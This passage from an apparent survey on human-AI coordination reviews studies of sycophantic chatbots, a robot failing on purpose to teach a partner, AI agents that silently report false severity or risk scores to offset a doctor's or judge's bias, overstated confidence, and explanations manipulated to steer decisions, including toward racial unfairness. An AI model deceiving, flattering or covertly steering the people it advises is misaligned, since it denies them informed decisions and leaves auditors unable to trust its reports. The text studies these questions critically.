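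Zhu and colleagues then had an algorithm estimate θ from the user's moves. It keeps many guesses about the user's memory, simulates what each would lead the user to do, and gives more weight to the guesses that match what the user actually does. The average error fell by 90% within 45 steps and by 95% within 78. The estimate was less certain early on because users with different values of θ can behave alike. In one run with a true θ of 0.4, the estimate remained uncertain between 0.4 and 0.6 for a while.

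Finally, they trained an assistant that knew the correct end of the maze but not how good the user's memory was. It could do nothing, remind the user of the object at a small penalty, or tell them where to go at a larger penalty. It rarely interrupted users with good memories, and gave moderately forgetful users many more hints, often just before they had to turn. For users with the worst memories, who would forget a reminder at once, it relied more on direct instructions.

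This example shows why the cause of a bias matters, since a reminder helps someone who forgets but would be useless to someone who remembers perfectly and chooses at random. But the test favored the algorithm, which knew how the maze worked and what form the forgetting took, and had to find only one unknown number. Real people forget in less orderly ways and also make other kinds of mistakes. The results show which kind of help the assistant chose, but not how much real users would benefit from it.

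*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced Overcooked, the cooking game from the last section, as a research test. It found that in this busier task, agents trained without humans played poorly with people, while agents built around even a very simple model of human play did significantly better.

That model came from recordings. In *Cognitive Bias for Human-AI Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2024) instead use what psychologists already know about human error. They create a pool of artificial partners with human biases and train an agent to best-respond to the whole pool. A related project page, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives examples of these biases, including confirmation bias, loss aversion and anchoring, which is the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information one receives. Bansal and colleagues report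 that their method performed better in Overcooked than methods that trained agents with partners without such biases.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) uses a broader idea of bias. Its training partners have hidden preferences, such as wanting to cook with tomatoes when the game rewards onion soup at least as well. The resulting agent scored higher than earlier ones, including in games with real people. But someone who dislikes onions is biased only by the standard of the game's score, so an agent that follows their preference may increase their true payoff while earning the team fewer points.

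These results make it plausible that training with biased partners helps, but they don't show that the biases themselves are responsible. *OvercookedV2* (2025) describes how easily ordinary agents fail in the original game. In the simplest kitchen, a person who leaves plates on several counters can cause an agent to stand in a corner, or to pick up and put down the same onion repeatedly. Biased partners create many unusual situations like this during training, and an agent might benefit from the variety without learning anything about how people think. Comparing biased partners with equally varied partners who make random errors would help separate the two explanations.

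Modeling a particular bias has a clearer benefit when a wrong prediction would be dangerous. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab give the example of a driver who may try to run a traffic light. A robot car that assumes drivers are rational, apart from some random noise, will predict that this driver stops. The researchers used prospect theory to model how people treat risk, and found that robots with this model worked with people more safely and efficiently. In this example, the robot car can help the driver without sharing their goals, because both do better by avoiding a crash.

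Adapting to people can also require an AI to give up some of its own accuracy. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) studies AI systems that advise people who make the final decision. The most accurate adviser may not produce the best decisions, because advice only helps if people act on it, and it adds little where they would have been right anyway. The study's system switches between specialized models, each less accurate than a standard one. This raised the accuracy of the final decisions by up to 9% over the standard model and up to 6% over a single model designed around human behavior.

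## What changes when the human adapts in return?

People's biases rarely stay the same. People see what an AI agent does, revise their expectations of it and change how they act, so an agent that adapts to a person also shapes how that person acts next. A best response to the person's current behavior can therefore backfire, as it did for the machine in the cursor experiments. A choice that looks wasteful now can also help later by changing what the person expects.

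### How an accommodating agent confirms a doubt

Suppose the AI agent in the stag hunt from the first section would hunt stag with a willing partner, but the human expects it to hunt stag only 60% of the time. Stag is then worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 to the human and hare is worth 3, so the human hunts hare. An accommodating agent, which best-responds to what it sees, hunts hare too. Both get 3 in every round. Everything the human sees supports the doubt, so the human never learns that the agent would hunt stag with a willing partner.

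Suppose the agent hunts stag whatever the human does, and the human starts with a belief equivalent to having seen the agent hunt stag six times and hare four times. After *n* more rounds of stag, the human expects stag with probability (6 + *n*)/(10 + *n*). This probability reaches the 75% threshold after six rounds, which leaves the human indifferent between stag and hare. After the seventh round it exceeds the threshold, and the human switches to stag.

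Over the seven rounds, the agent loses 21 because it gets nothing when hunting hare would have given it 3 per round, while the human still gets 3 per round from hare and loses nothing. Both then get 4 per round, so the agent makes up its loss after 21 further rounds. A self-interested agent should therefore hunt stag unconditionally only if it expects more than 28 rounds in total. An agent that maximized the sum of the two payoffs would make up the loss within 11 further rounds, and one that maximized only the human's payoff would need just eight rounds in total to benefit.

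The longer the agent waits, the more rounds of stag it must play later. Each round in which it accommodates the human by playing hare adds an observation of hare, which takes three rounds of stag to offset.

| Rounds of accommodation first | Human's belief in stag by then | Rounds of stag needed | Cost to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 7 | 21 |
| 5 | 40% | 22 | 66 |
| 10 | 30% | 37 | 111 |
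| 20 | 20% | 67 | 201 |

The calculation assumes that the human can see the agent's choices. A human who saw only their own payoff would learn nothing about those choices, because hare always yields 3 points. The calculation also assumes that the human treats the agent as choosing stag with a fixed probability. A human who realized that the agent was deliberately giving up 3 points a round might switch to stag sooner.

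Remembering past rounds does not reliably help simulated players escape poor play. When Waldner and colleagues let players remember the last two rounds of their milder stag hunt, most pairings settled on stag, much as they had without memory. But the AI learners gravitated to the mixed equilibrium, where each player hunts stag half the time and averages 1.5 points instead of 3. An AI learner paired with a learning human also ended up there under one of the three reference points.

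### When a chatbot supplies the evidence

A chatbot can confirm a mistaken belief through the examples it chooses. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) compares two chatbots that answer a user who holds hypothesis *h*\*. The impartial chatbot draws its examples from the true distribution, while the sycophantic one draws them from *p*(*d* | *h*\*), the distribution we would expect if the user were right. The user doesn't know that the sycophantic chatbot chooses examples this way, and updates by Bayes' rule as if they were independent evidence.

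Averaged over many such users, the examples teach nothing:

E[*p*(*h* | *d*)] = *p*(*h*).

If users on average gave the truth a probability of 30% before the conversation, their average will still be 30% afterward, but each user becomes steadily more certain of the hypothesis they started with. A mistaken assumption about where the examples come from is enough to cause this, even in users without confirmation bias.

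Batista and Griffiths tested the argument with 557 participants, who tried to discover a rule for sequences of three numbers. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Everyone started with 2-4-6. Over three rounds, they guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. Someone who guessed "increases by two" might see 8-10-12 from a chatbot instructed to confirm guesses, or 2-8-14 from one instructed to contradict them.

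| Chatbot | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Confirmed the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Had no instructions about which sequences to show | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Participants did about as badly with the ordinary chatbot as with the one that confirmed guesses on purpose. The comparison with random numbers is the strongest evidence here. Participants whose guesses the chatbot contradicted did not find the rule significantly more often than those whose guesses it confirmed, perhaps because a sequence like 2-8-14 suggests another overly narrow rule. The task was short and participants cared little about the answer, so the results are weak evidence about beliefs that people hold dear.

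*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated users who reason perfectly to study whether it would help if chatbots told only the truth, or if users knew about the flattery. A user begins undecided between a true and a false claim. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion drawn from their current belief, and the chatbot reports one of two facts. Each fact has a 60% chance of supporting the true claim. A sycophantic reply is whichever report best supports the stated opinion, whether or not the report is accurate.

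Each piece of support multiplies the odds of a claim by 1.5, so a net 12 pieces are enough to move an undecided user past 99% confidence. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users became that confident in the false claim. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, users did so significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot.

Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but didn't remove it. If each fact has a 40% chance of supporting the false claim, the chance that at least one of two facts supports it is 1 − 0.6² = 64%. Simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and tried to infer how much, were also less vulnerable but not immune. This partly answers a question that the approval model of Xu and colleagues left open, since noticing flattery does not fully protect even an ideal reasoner. The simulations can't show how often real users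 are misled, because real users also have friends, other sources of information and limited patience.

### Steering a human who has the wrong model

An agent that shares the human's goal but knows the world better can't simply act on its knowledge if the human can undo what it does. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) calls this the helper-AI problem. In the paper's example, a driver overestimates rare dangers and wrongly takes the wheel from an automated car.

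In their model, both players receive the same reward in each state of the world. The AI agent knows the true probabilities μ<sub>1</sub> of moving from one state to another, while the human believes in different probabilities, μ<sub>2</sub>. The agent leads, as in a Stackelberg game, by committing to a policy π<sub>1</sub>. The human then chooses the policy that is best according to μ<sub>2</sub>, and the agent picks its commitment with this response in mind:

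π<sub>1</sub>\* = arg max<sub>π<sub>1</sub></sub> *u*<sub>1</sub>(π<sub>1</sub>, BR<sub>2</sub>(π<sub>1</sub>)).

Here *u*<sub>1</sub> is the expected reward under the true probabilities, and BR<sub>2</sub> is the human's best response under the mistaken ones. Dimitrakakis and colleagues see this response as the one the human settles on after getting used to the agent.

A small example with three lanes shows what the agent gains. The human can override the car's choice of lane, but doing so reduces the human's payoff by 1.

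| Lane | True value | Human's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8 | 2 |
| Middle | 7 | 4.5 |
| Slow | 5 | 5 |

A naive agent, which assumes that the human sees the road as it does, picks the fast lane. The human thinks this lane is worth 2 and overriding is worth 5 − 1 = 4, so they move to the slow lane. The true payoff is then 4, less than the 5 from letting the human drive all along. An agent that knows the human's estimates picks the middle lane. The human would still prefer the slow lane, but not by enough to justify losing 1 by overriding, so both get 7.

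Randomizing helps a little more. If the human has to decide before seeing which lane the car takes, they will tolerate the fast lane up to 20% of the time, and the true payoff rises to 7.2.

Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that the no-harm argument from the last section carries over, so an agent that knows the human's model does at least as well as a naive one. They also limit how much a naive agent can lose:

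loss ≤ 2‖μ<sub>1</sub> − μ<sub>2</sub>‖<sub>1</sub> / (1 − γ)²,

where the numerator contains the largest gap between the two sets of probabilities and γ is the discount factor. Two of the three referees whose reports appear in NIPS's *Multi-View Decision Processes* (2017) found such limits hard to interpret. The numbers bear them out. With rewards between 0 and 1 and the discount factor of 0.95 from the experiments, the total reward can't exceed 20. If the human misjudges a single accident probability by more than 1.25 percentage points, the formula allows a loss greater than 20, so it says nothing.

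Finding the best commitment is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in all cases. The human's current action depends on everything the agent has committed to do later, and the best policy may depend on how the players reached the current state. The researchers therefore work backward from the last step. For each action the human might take, they find the agent's best mixture of actions that would lead the human to take it, then keep the best of these mixtures. One referee objected that this method doesn't guarantee how close the result is to the optimum.

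The experiments used only simulated humans. In one, an agent and a human shared control of a car on a highway, and the human overestimated the risk of accidents by a factor of up to 50. In the other, they searched for food and maintained a shelter. In both, agents that knew the human's model did considerably better than naive ones. As in the three-lane example, when the penalty for overriding was low, the naive agent did worse than a human in full control. Raising the penalty brought the results closer to the optimum, but only because the agent was assumed to be right about the world. If the agent were the one that misjudged the risk of accidents, a high penalty for overriding would remove the protection against its errors.

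The human in this model adapts to the agent's policy but never learns about the road. A real driver might notice that the middle lane is safe, or that the car keeps avoiding their preferred lane. Hidden adjustments on both sides could then escalate. Dimitrakakis and colleagues left modeling a learning human to future work.

Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes*, study a human partner who keeps changing and assume only a limit on how fast. If the human's policy changes by at most about *T*<sup>−α</sup> from one episode to the next, where *T* is the number of episodes and α is above zero, their algorithm's average regret, given the policies the human actually used, shrinks to zero as *T* grows. If the changes don't shrink in this way, achieving the same result is computationally hard under a standard assumption.

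Low regret is a weak goal when the human reacts to the agent. Consider a stag hunt with shared payoffs, where two stag hunters get 4 each, two hare hunters get 3 each, and a mismatch earns both nothing. An agent that hunts hare with a human who always hunts hare has no regret, since hunting stag would have earned it nothing. Radanovic and colleagues therefore add a condition on the game under which low regret guarantees some fraction of the best joint payoff. The fraction depends on how much the agent's half of the best joint plan still earns when the human does something else. In this stag hunt it earns nothing, so the guaranteed fraction is zero.

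### Failing on purpose to teach

In the stag hunt, the agent changed the human's expectations by accepting a loss. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) examines when a robot should do this. The robot knows the payoffs of a shared task, but the human doesn't. In each round, the robot acts and the human responds with the action that seems best to them. With probability α, the human then learns the true payoffs of the action the robot just took, but nothing about its other actions. The researchers call this partial adaptation.

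A human and a robot had to clear a table together over three rounds. The robot could do nothing, pick up the closest bottle, or pick up both bottles. People didn't know that the robot would knock a bin off the table unless they moved the bin, or that the far bottle was too heavy for the robot unless they emptied it. The payoff was the number of objects that ended up in the bins.

| Robot | Human clears cups | Human also moves bin | Human also empties bottle |
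|---|---|---|---|
| Stays idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up closest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The researchers assumed that people would begin by only clearing cups, and set α at 0.9. The next table shows the resulting expected payoffs.

| Robot's plan | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Closest bottle every time | 1 | 2.8 | 2.98 | 6.78 |
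| Both bottles every time | 0 | 3.6 | 3.96 | 7.56 |
| Closest bottle once, then both | 1 | 0 | 3.6 | 4.6 |

In the best plan, the robot first tries to lift both bottles and fails, which is the worst possible outcome for that round but shows the human what it needs. With only two rounds, this plan would earn 3.6 and staying idle would earn 4, so the failed attempt is worthwhile only if enough time remains to use the lesson. Over three rounds, it is worthwhile only if the human also learns with a probability above about 63%.

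A robot that expects complete adaptation makes a different mistake by assuming that any demonstration teaches the human everything. It therefore starts with the closest bottle and expects a total of 8.56. But seeing the bin fall doesn't show the human that the other bottle is too heavy, and the plan's actual value is 4.6.

Nikolaidis and colleagues compared the two robots with 60 participants recruited on a university campus. Teams whose robot assumed partial adaptation earned 42% more than teams whose robot assumed complete adaptation. In a version where the experimenter asked people what they had learned and told the robot their answers, the difference was 52%. People didn't behave quite as the model assumed. Only 73% of those who had seen the robot fail responded correctly in the second round, though everyone did by the third, and some participants emptied the bottle before they had any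 reason to.

The study is good evidence that a robot should not expect one demonstration to teach a person everything. It is weaker evidence that the robot should fail on purpose, because the study did not test a robot that simply explained the problem. When the robot failed to lift the bottle, the experimenter also told participants that its motors had exceeded their limits. In separate simulations with randomly generated payoffs, the advantage of assuming partial adaptation shrank over long interactions because the simulated humans eventually learned everything anyway.

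### How much trust is enough?

Teaching the human sacrifices less reward when the agent can start with tasks where the human's doubts don't matter. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, had a robot clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table while a human decided whether to intervene. Intervening always gave a reward of 0. Letting the robot clear the glass gave 3 if it succeeded and −9 if it failed, so this was worthwhile only if the robot was more than 75% likely to succeed. The threshold was 67% for the can and 0% for a bottle, since dropping a bottle carried no penalty.

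A robot that ignored trust reached for the valuable glass first, and people who doubted it intervened. The trust-aware robot started with the bottles and took the glass only once it estimated that trust was high enough. It based this estimate on people's decisions and a model of how successes and failures change trust. In experiments with 201 people online and 20 people working with a real robot, participants intervened significantly less often with the trust-aware robot. Unlike the agent that hunted stag alone for seven rounds, this robot gave up almost nothing to gain trust, since it had to move the bottles anyway.

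More trust isn't always better. When the robot in the model was likely to drop the glass, its best plan with an overly trusting human was to fail deliberately with a bottle, so that the human would intervene before it reached the glass. This robot had no way to speak, but a robot that could speak would do better to tell people that it is bad with glasses.

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) found both kinds of error among doctors who diagnosed written cases with advice from a simulated AI. The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

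The researchers then had the AI adapt by giving reasons for its advice when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. With doctors and with laypeople who answered science questions, this reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. Forcing people to pause helped when they trusted the AI too much but not when they trusted it too little. These results come from real participants, but each condition had only 20 doctors or 30 laypeople. The results also depended on asking people after every question how much they trusted the AI. Estimates based on behavior alone weren't accurate enough to identify moments of very high or low trust.

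### Agreeing, disagreeing and staying silent

An adviser can also earn trust by agreeing with people. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, the study of switching advisers from the last section, assumes that people ignore advice when they feel confident. When they feel unsure, they follow it with probability *r*, the share of their confident judgments that the AI agrees with. In this model, the more often an AI contradicts people's confident judgments, the less likely they are to follow its advice when they need help.

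Suppose people who feel unsure are right half the time on their own, and follow an adviser in those cases as often as it agrees with their confident judgments. One adviser agrees with 95% of their confident judgments and is right in 60% of the unsure cases, so people are right in 59.5% of the unsure cases. A second adviser agrees with only 60% of their confident judgments but is right in 80% of the unsure cases. People follow it less often, but they are right in 68% of the unsure cases. If an AI could act like the first adviser when people are confident and like the second when they are unsure, they would be right in 78.5% of the unsure cases.

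The proposed system trains one model to predict people's confident judgments and another to be accurate where people are unsure. For each case, it shows the advice of whichever model is more confident. The test cases were photographs of dogs and everyday objects.

| AI adviser | Adviser's own accuracy | Accuracy of final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65.1% |
| Standard | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to agree | 61.7% | 60.7% |
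| Trained to complement | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the team's result | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switches between two models | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The researchers tested this advice on simulated people rather than live participants. They simulated the human judgments from a pilot study with 4,644 labels for 500 images, and generated the final decisions with the same reliance rule that had guided the design. The switching system was also much more accurate than the standard model, so some of the gain may come from having two networks instead of one. A comparison with an equally accurate adviser that ignored trust would show how much the agreement contributes.

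Batista and Griffiths' results suggest that an AI can do harm by agreeing with someone's confident errors. Agreement can raise confidence, and if a person became confident about more cases, the AI could help in fewer. In the model, by contrast, such agreement does no harm because confident people ignore the AI anyway.

An AI sometimes does best to withhold advice, because unnecessary advice can teach people to ignore it. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) describes a driver whose car warns of a collision every time they pull into their garage, until they stop listening to its warnings anywhere. In the paper's model, engagement is the probability θ that the person follows the AI's advice, which is always correct. Advice that the person didn't need lowers engagement to (1 − η)θ, where η sets how quickly engagement changes. Advice that prevents an error raises it to θ + η(1 − θ),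 and so does an error that the person makes alone. With η = 0.3, five unnecessary warnings in a row reduce engagement from 100% to 17%.

In the simulations, people were always right in familiar situations and right 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. When the two alternated every 20 steps, an AI that planned ahead stayed silent in familiar situations, and people made 91% of their decisions correctly, compared with 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. Silence helped less when situations changed at random, with 86.6% of decisions correct compared with 83.6% with constant advice. If people were right 80% of the time or less in familiar situations, the AI did best by always giving advice.

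Steyvers and Mayer used no human participants and say that behavioral studies still need to test their assumptions. Two strong assumptions are that people can tell whether they would have been right without the AI's advice, and that they infer nothing when the AI gives none. A driver who learned that the car stays quiet only when all is well would start to take silence to mean that the road is safe. This would be useful if the AI were always right, but dangerous if it sometimes missed a hazard.

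### When reliance becomes a collective habit

People adapt to each other's use of AI as well as to the AI. Hila's delegation–verification dilemma starts with one person who decides how carefully to check an AI system's output. Their options range from accepting a conclusion only after working through the reasons themselves to accepting it by default. They adjust how carefully they check in response to their trust in the system, the errors they notice and the effort checking takes.

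These signals can mislead. Someone who never checks the AI's work will notice few errors, so they keep trusting it and have no reason to start checking. Hila expects people who care mainly about output to settle into this pattern. People who want to understand a subject would delegate more as their trust grows and less when errors appear, and cautious people would keep checking whatever matters most.

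What is sensible for one person may be bad for everyone. Hila models the payoff from delegating as

*U*(*n*) = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*,

where *n* is how many people delegate, *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort involved and *r* is the benefit of working the same way as others. Quality may improve at first, but it eventually falls as undetected errors spread and people lose the ability to judge the output.

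Hila gives no numbers, but a simple case shows how a group can get stuck. Let *n* be the share of people who delegate, and suppose *P* = 10 − 6*n*, *C* = 2 and *r* = 3. The payoff from delegating is then 5 however many people do it, because the benefit of conformity exactly offsets the decline in quality. Suppose careful checking produces results of quality 12, takes 4 units of effort, and brings the same benefit of working like others. Its payoff is 3 + 3(1 − *n*).

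If everyone checks, each person gets 6 and would get 5 by delegating, so nobody switches. If everyone delegates, each gets 5 and would get 3 by checking alone. Both are equilibria, and once more than a third of people delegate, the rest do better by delegating too. If lack of practice raises the effort of checking from 4 to more than 6, everyone checking is no longer an equilibrium.

This example has the structure of a stag hunt, but Hila describes the central problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by delegating, whatever others do. People in a stag hunt who trust each other only need to agree to start checking together, but in a prisoner's dilemma each would still gain by breaking that agreement, so they need rules and penalties. Hila proposes that small groups discuss and settle on norms for disclosing AI use and documenting sources, which Hila treats as a coordination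 game, and that organizations require audits and penalize careless use.

Hila considers three collective outcomes plausible. In delegation lock-in, careful people give up checking because they can't keep pace with those who don't check. In "stratified assurance", a minority continues to check. In the third, institutions enforce standards for showing where information came from. The analysis uses no data or simulations, so it can't establish which outcome is most likely or how close any real group is to a tipping point. A good first step would be to measure how the payoff from careful work changes as more colleagues delegate.

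## May an AI agent silently compensate for a human's bias?

The automated car that settled for the middle lane influenced its driver openly. An AI agent that supplies information can also influence a person by changing that information. If it expects the person to overestimate a score, it can report a lower one, and the person may then make the right decision without knowing why. An agent compensates when it shifts its output to offset an error or a differing goal that it expects from the human.

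Swaminathan and Danks (2024), in *Bias Mitigation via Compensation*, argue that AI agents can learn to compensate silently for human bias without anyone intending it, and that this is sometimes ethically acceptable even when it deceives people. A revised version, *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation*, appeared at a NeurIPS workshop later that year. It starts from the idea that an AI should adapt to each user's values, but if someone else's measure determines the team's success, the agent may instead treat the user's values as a deficiency to work around.

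### How a reward for the right decision produces a false report

Swaminathan and Danks use the example of a doctor who prefers surgery. Suppose the AI agent scores the severity of each patient's condition from 0 to 10, and the doctor decides whether to operate. The agent earns a reward when the patient gets the right treatment, which is surgery if the severity is at least 7. The doctor adds two points to every score and operates if the result is at least 7.

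A patient with a severity of 6 then looks like an 8 and has an unnecessary operation. If the agent reports 4 instead, the doctor reads it as 6 and doesn't operate. In general, if the true severity is *s*, the agent subtracts *k* and the doctor adds *b*, the doctor operates when

*s* − *k* + *b* ≥ 7.

The table shows the wrong decisions among eleven patients, one at each severity.

| | Doctor adds 0 | Doctor adds 2 | Doctor adds 4 |
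|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent subtracts 0** | None | 2 unnecessary operations | 4 unnecessary operations |
| **Agent subtracts 2** | 2 missed operations | None | 2 unnecessary operations |
| **Agent subtracts 4** | 4 missed operations | 2 missed operations | None |

The agent can find the best offset without any concept of deceit. If the doctor adds two points, subtracting one point prevents one unnecessary operation and subtracting two prevents both, but subtracting three would deny surgery to the patient at severity 7. A learning algorithm that tries slightly different offsets and keeps whichever earns more reward will therefore stop at two.

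This argument is sound, but it depends on what the agent is rewarded for. An agent rewarded for accurate scores would have no reason to distort them. The agent also needs feedback about outcomes and enough cases with the same doctor to discover the pattern. The argument therefore shows that compensating for bias can increase the agent's reward, but it doesn't show that every agent with a team goal will learn to do so.

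The earlier result that best-responding to a fixed bias does no harm applies here only to the team's payoff, which the agent maximizes. By the doctor's own standard, the agent's compensation leads to too few operations.

### When the doctor stops adding points, or adds more

Suppose the doctor attends a training course and stops adding points, but the agent keeps subtracting two. Patients at severities 7 and 8 now appear as 5 and 6, and the doctor sends them home. The same thing happens if a colleague without the bias takes over the shift, or if another hospital relies on the recorded score, because the lowered score leads to the right decision only when the reader adds the points back.

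How sure the agent needs to be depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose a missed operation is three times as bad as an unnecessary one, and there is a probability *p* that the doctor has stopped adding points. Subtracting two then has an expected loss of 6*p*, while reporting the truth has an expected loss of 2(1 − *p*). The false report is better only if *p* is below 25%, so the agent must be more than 75% sure that the bias is still there.

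The doctor might also notice, because a surgeon can see during an operation how severe the condition is. If individual cases typically differ from the score by two points in either direction, an average gap of two points in one direction after 16 operations is four times its standard error, which is hard to attribute to chance.

The doctor's next move depends on why they were adding points. If they had misunderstood the scale and also want to operate only from 7 upward, they want their offset to match the agent's. Any matching pair of offsets is then an equilibrium, including zero for both, which the agent can reach by explaining the scale.

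If the doctor really wants to operate from 5 upward, they want their offset to be two points larger than the agent's, while the agent wants the two to be equal. No pair of fixed offsets satisfies both, so the doctor adds four, the agent subtracts four, the doctor adds six, and so on. Swaminathan and Danks recognize the danger of such loops. Once the agent subtracts eight, it reports 0 for every patient up to severity 8, and the score no longer separates those who need surgery from those who don't.

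An agent that can adjust individual scores could avoid some of these problems by reporting 4 for patients at severities 5 and 6 and the true score for everyone else. This prevents both of the unnecessary operations, and it causes no missed ones if the doctor stops adding points. But the altered scores are still false, and they are harder to detect because every patient who is operated on has an accurate score.

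The agent may not need to report a false number. Suppose it gives only a yes-or-no recommendation based on the threshold of 7, the doctor knows this, and the doctor values an operation at the patient's severity minus 4.5, which is positive from 5 upward. After a "no", the doctor can infer that the severity is between 0 and 6. If these severities are equally common, their average is 3 and operating is worth −1.5 on average, so the doctor follows the advice. The doctor also follows a "yes", because the severity is then at least 7 and operating is worth at least 2.5.

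This is an equilibrium in which the agent withholds detail but doesn't lie. The equilibrium would fail if most patients who received a "no" had severity 5 or 6, or if the doctor could easily measure severity without the agent.

### The signaling game and its impossible probability

Swaminathan and Danks also present a signaling game, in which one player has private information and sends a message before the other responds. The AI agent sends either plain data or a recommendation, and the human decides how to respond without knowing whether the agent is honest.

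The solution published as a mixed equilibrium is not an equilibrium, because it requires the human to give one of the replies with probability 59/37, or about 1.59, and a probability can't exceed 1. The algebra for finding a mixed equilibrium doesn't guarantee probabilities between 0 and 1, so an analyst has to check them.

The game has other equilibria. Suppose the human is initially 60% confident that the agent is honest. In one equilibrium under the published payoffs, both types of agent send plain data and the human trusts it. The two types receive 2 and 1, and the human's expected payoff is 1.32. Because both types send the same message, the human learns nothing from it about the agent's type.

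Both types could also send a recommendation and receive a payoff of 0.7 each. But if the human trusted plain data, as they would at 60% confidence, one type would gain 1.3 and the other 0.3 by switching to it. The recommendation equilibrium therefore holds only if the human would take plain data as strong evidence of dishonesty. This suspicion is hard to justify, since both types would benefit from sending plain data to a trusting human.

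With the correction, the game no longer supports the claim that deception emerges naturally when agents learn. If anything, sharing the data is the more attractive outcome for both types. The game is also a poor model of the doctor example because neither message is a distorted report, and recommending against surgery is quite different from recording a 6 as a 4.

The reward argument still holds, because it requires only that the agent gets more reward when the doctor decides correctly and that its reports can influence the decision. The paper also includes simulations of agents that learn to interact. Simulations can show that agents can learn such behavior, but not how a real doctor would respond to it.

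### Silent adjustments with real people

The closest human test of the doctor example concerns confidence instead of severity. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) had people answer questions about paintings, city photographs, sarcasm and incomes, then showed them advice with a confidence level and let them revise their answers. In the initial data, people changed their responses only about half the time, even though the advice was usually more accurate than they were.

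The researchers fitted a model of how people use advice and used it to choose how much to overstate the confidence. The adjustment never changed which answer the advice favored. They then randomly gave 50 new participants per task either the original or the overstated confidence. Overstating it increased final accuracy in nearly all tasks. In a follow-up in Britain, accuracy rose by 8.5% for paintings and 1.7% for cities.

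The gains were largest where the advice was correct about 90% of the time, and smaller where it was correct 78% of the time. We would expect this, because exaggeration makes people more likely to follow bad advice as well as good advice. The researchers' model predicted that people would be most likely to change their response when the advice was confident and wrong.

Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their method can mislead users, and they advise against using it in practice. They didn't test experts, and they assumed that people would not adapt over time. Their results are good evidence that a false confidence level can improve a layperson's next answer, but they don't show what happens once people learn that the AI sometimes reports 90% confidence when its actual confidence is 70%.

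Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, altered the explanations an AI gave for its advice. These were scores that supposedly showed how much each fact, such as a person's age or occupation, had contributed to the recommendation. The researchers trained models on the choices of 272 people to predict how others would respond to such explanations, then searched for ones that would lead people to a chosen decision.

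When the target was the decision most likely to be correct, accuracy improved significantly in three of four tasks: predicting incomes, predicting whether defendants would reoffend, and detecting biased text. It did not improve in detecting toxic text, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

The same method also worked for a harmful purpose. In the reoffending task, the researchers chose explanations to make people predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. The gap in false positives between the two groups was significantly larger than with ordinary explanations. The altered explanations also made decisions significantly less fair in the income and biased-text tasks.

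Participants rated the altered explanations just as transparent and useful as the ordinary ones. However, each participant saw only one kind and had no warning that anyone might have changed it. The study shows that the changes didn't stand out, but it doesn't show that a suspicious user with a record of past cases would miss them.

Even the helpful version is hard to defend as an explanation. The search began with random numbers and adjusted them until the model predicted the desired choice, with the constraint that their total still support the AI's recommendation. It used no information about how the AI had reached that recommendation, so the reasons that improved people's decisions had nothing to do with the system they were relying on.

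### Protecting patients and defendants

The main argument for compensation is that it protects people who bear the consequences of a decision they don't make. In the doctor example, the agent overrides the doctor for the patient's good, not the doctor's own, so it isn't being paternalistic toward the doctor. A doctor's authority to operate exists for the patient's benefit, so a preference for unnecessary surgery deserves little respect. If honest scores lead to unnecessary operations, anyone who insists on honesty has to justify the harm to patients.

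But the patient may also be deceived. Someone who hears that their condition is a 4 might skip a follow-up appointment they would have kept for a 6. They might also have wanted surgery after weighing the pain against the risk, and they can't make that choice with a false number. Their informed consent is still necessary even when the false number protects their health.

Suppose a judge adds two points to the risk scores of defendants from one group. An agent could subtract two from those scores so that defendants who pose the same risk receive the same treatment. The file would then show a 4 for one defendant and a 6 for another who is equally dangerous, and an appeal judge without the bias would treat the first defendant too leniently.

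An auditor would have a problem too, because scores that differ by race for equally risky people are what we would expect from a discriminatory system. The auditor can't tell whether the scores correct a bias or create one without knowing how each judge reads them. In Li and Yin's results, the same technique did both, so this worry is more than theoretical.

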